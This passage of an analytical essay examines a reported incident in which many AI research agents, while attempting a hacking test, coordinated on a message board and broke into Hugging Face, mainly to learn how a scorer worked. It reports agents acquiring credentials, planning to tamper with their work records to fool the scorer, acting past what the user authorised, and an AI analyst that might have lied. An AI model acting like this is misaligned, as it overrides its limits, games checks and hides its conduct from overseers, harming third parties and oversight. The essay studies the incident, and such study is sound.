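OpenAI first said that the agents had broken in to steal solutions to the test, The Decoder reported. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the scorer worked. The agents already had a way to produce the right answers, but they believed that the scorer would read the records of their work and reject any answer they had got by cheating. They hoped to find clues at Hugging Face about how to fool it.

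The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Most had more than one reason.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared computers or login details | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
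| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

For about 60% of them, the main reason was to learn about the scorer, and for about 30% it was to find solutions or records, though the two reasons were often hard to tell apart. The investigators didn't have time to check the classifications carefully. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and they couldn't rule out that it had lied in its analysis. The 100 agents had all chosen to join, so the table doesn't cover the tens of thousands that never used the message board.

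Hundreds of agents attacked a company largely because they mistakenly believed that a scorer would check how they had got their answers. OpenAI had no such scorer, so the agents could have passed the test by submitting the answers they already had.

No one has found any sign that the agents were hostile to people. Some wrote that the attack went beyond what the user had authorised, and a few questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. At least 20% of the agents wanted to tamper with the records of what they had done. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents wrote that they wanted to fool the automated scorer rather than people. The modest goal of passing a test led the agents to look for computers, login details, allies and ways to hide their cheating.

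This strongly supports one part of the instrumental argument, that harm doesn't require hatred. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, calls the incident "exactly what has been predicted". The incident is also harder to blame on unclear instructions than the shutdown experiment was. ExploitGym's instructions made clear that agents could use only the specified flaw and would fail if they used anything else. But requests from other agents may have looked like instructions too, and OpenAI had trained its agents to work together in some situations.

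The agents' aims were still very narrow. They had broken into Hugging Face, a company that much of the AI industry uses, and spent their time there looking for information about a test. At least one agent refused to join the attack, and another kept going but avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines. When Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents, some of them simply told the others or decided to wait. But the investigators didn't examine the next few days, when OpenAI says that agents got further into its own systems.

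Self-preservation also mattered less than the instrumental argument might suggest. Several agents ran experiments that could end their own runs, or make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others. One of them wrote that its chances were probably close to zero anyway, so sacrificing itself was rational. This is consistent with Bostrom's argument, since software may accept the loss of one copy if others can pursue the same goal. But many of these agents had different tasks, so helping the group often didn't advance their own. Imitation of human loyalty, as in the California study, or OpenAI's training might explain this better than pursuit of a final goal.

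Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that compared with the incidents of six months earlier, this one felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). Her percentage is an impression rather than a measurement, and it is easier to defend as a remark about the agents' ability than about their motives. The agents could organise themselves and break into a real company, and a takeover would probably require both abilities. But nothing in the report suggests that they wanted to control people.

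### Intelligence, numbers or access

The attack required considerable hacking skill, and individual discoveries mattered a lot. About 20% of the agents on the message board were taking part before one of them found a serious weakness in Hugging Face's systems. That share rose to more than 90% once another agent confirmed the weakness. The agents' judgement was much weaker than their hacking. Besides imagining the strict scorer, they repeatedly mistook random events for patterns. One agent that wanted to do something risky gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody replied.

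Working as a group made up for some of these weaknesses. Wijk and colleagues think the group did things that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have done alone. For example, an agent stopped running once it had submitted its answer, so it could never use what it learned about the scorer at that point, but it could arrange for the other agents to get the information. The agents also divided up the work, and one of them gave out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active.

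Copies of a model normally don't learn from each other's experience, but these did because they left notes. Their different tasks also gave them different things to try. In days rather than generations, they had become a crude version of what Henrich calls a collective brain.

OpenAI had given the agents computing power, time and a shared system for communicating, but not permission to enter Hugging Face. They got in anyway. This is a problem for Luuk's separation of intelligence from access, because skilled agents used a little access to get much more. But losing access did stop them. A large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, suddenly stopped running early on 12 July, probably because something outside their control had ended their runs. Activity dropped sharply, and Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day.

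All three seem to have been necessary, but we can't work out how much each contributed without repeating the incident with fewer agents, a weaker model or stricter permissions. The investigators had no access to the research model, which OpenAI had locked away after the attack.

### What these agents can't tell us about more powerful ones

The lack of any bid for power over humanity is only weakly reassuring, because these agents had almost nothing to gain from one. They had a few days to pass a test, and controlling the world wouldn't have helped. They also had very little chance of succeeding. In Tarsney's model, better odds alone can be enough to make an agent try for near-absolute power. So we can't infer from the behavior of weaker systems how an AI would use overwhelming power if it had it.

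More powerful systems also won't necessarily repeat the same behaviour on a larger scale. A more intelligent agent might have realised that nobody was checking its records, submitted its answer and left Hugging Face alone. Developers can also change how they train models after an incident. In the shutdown experiments, clearer instructions changed what models did, although a model that had learned to behave well only while people could stop it would pass the same tests.

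Knowing why the agents behaved as they did would provide better evidence. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and investigate the worst of them, to find the motives behind the behaviour and how training and the conditions of use produced those motives. The Hugging Face investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances.

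Those questions may become harder to answer. The investigators had more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and could not have read them all in six days without AI. Ryan Greenblatt, the investigator from Redwood Research, had no strong reason to think that GPT-5.6 Sol would sabotage the work, but Mother Jones reports that he doesn't expect to be able to say the same about future models.
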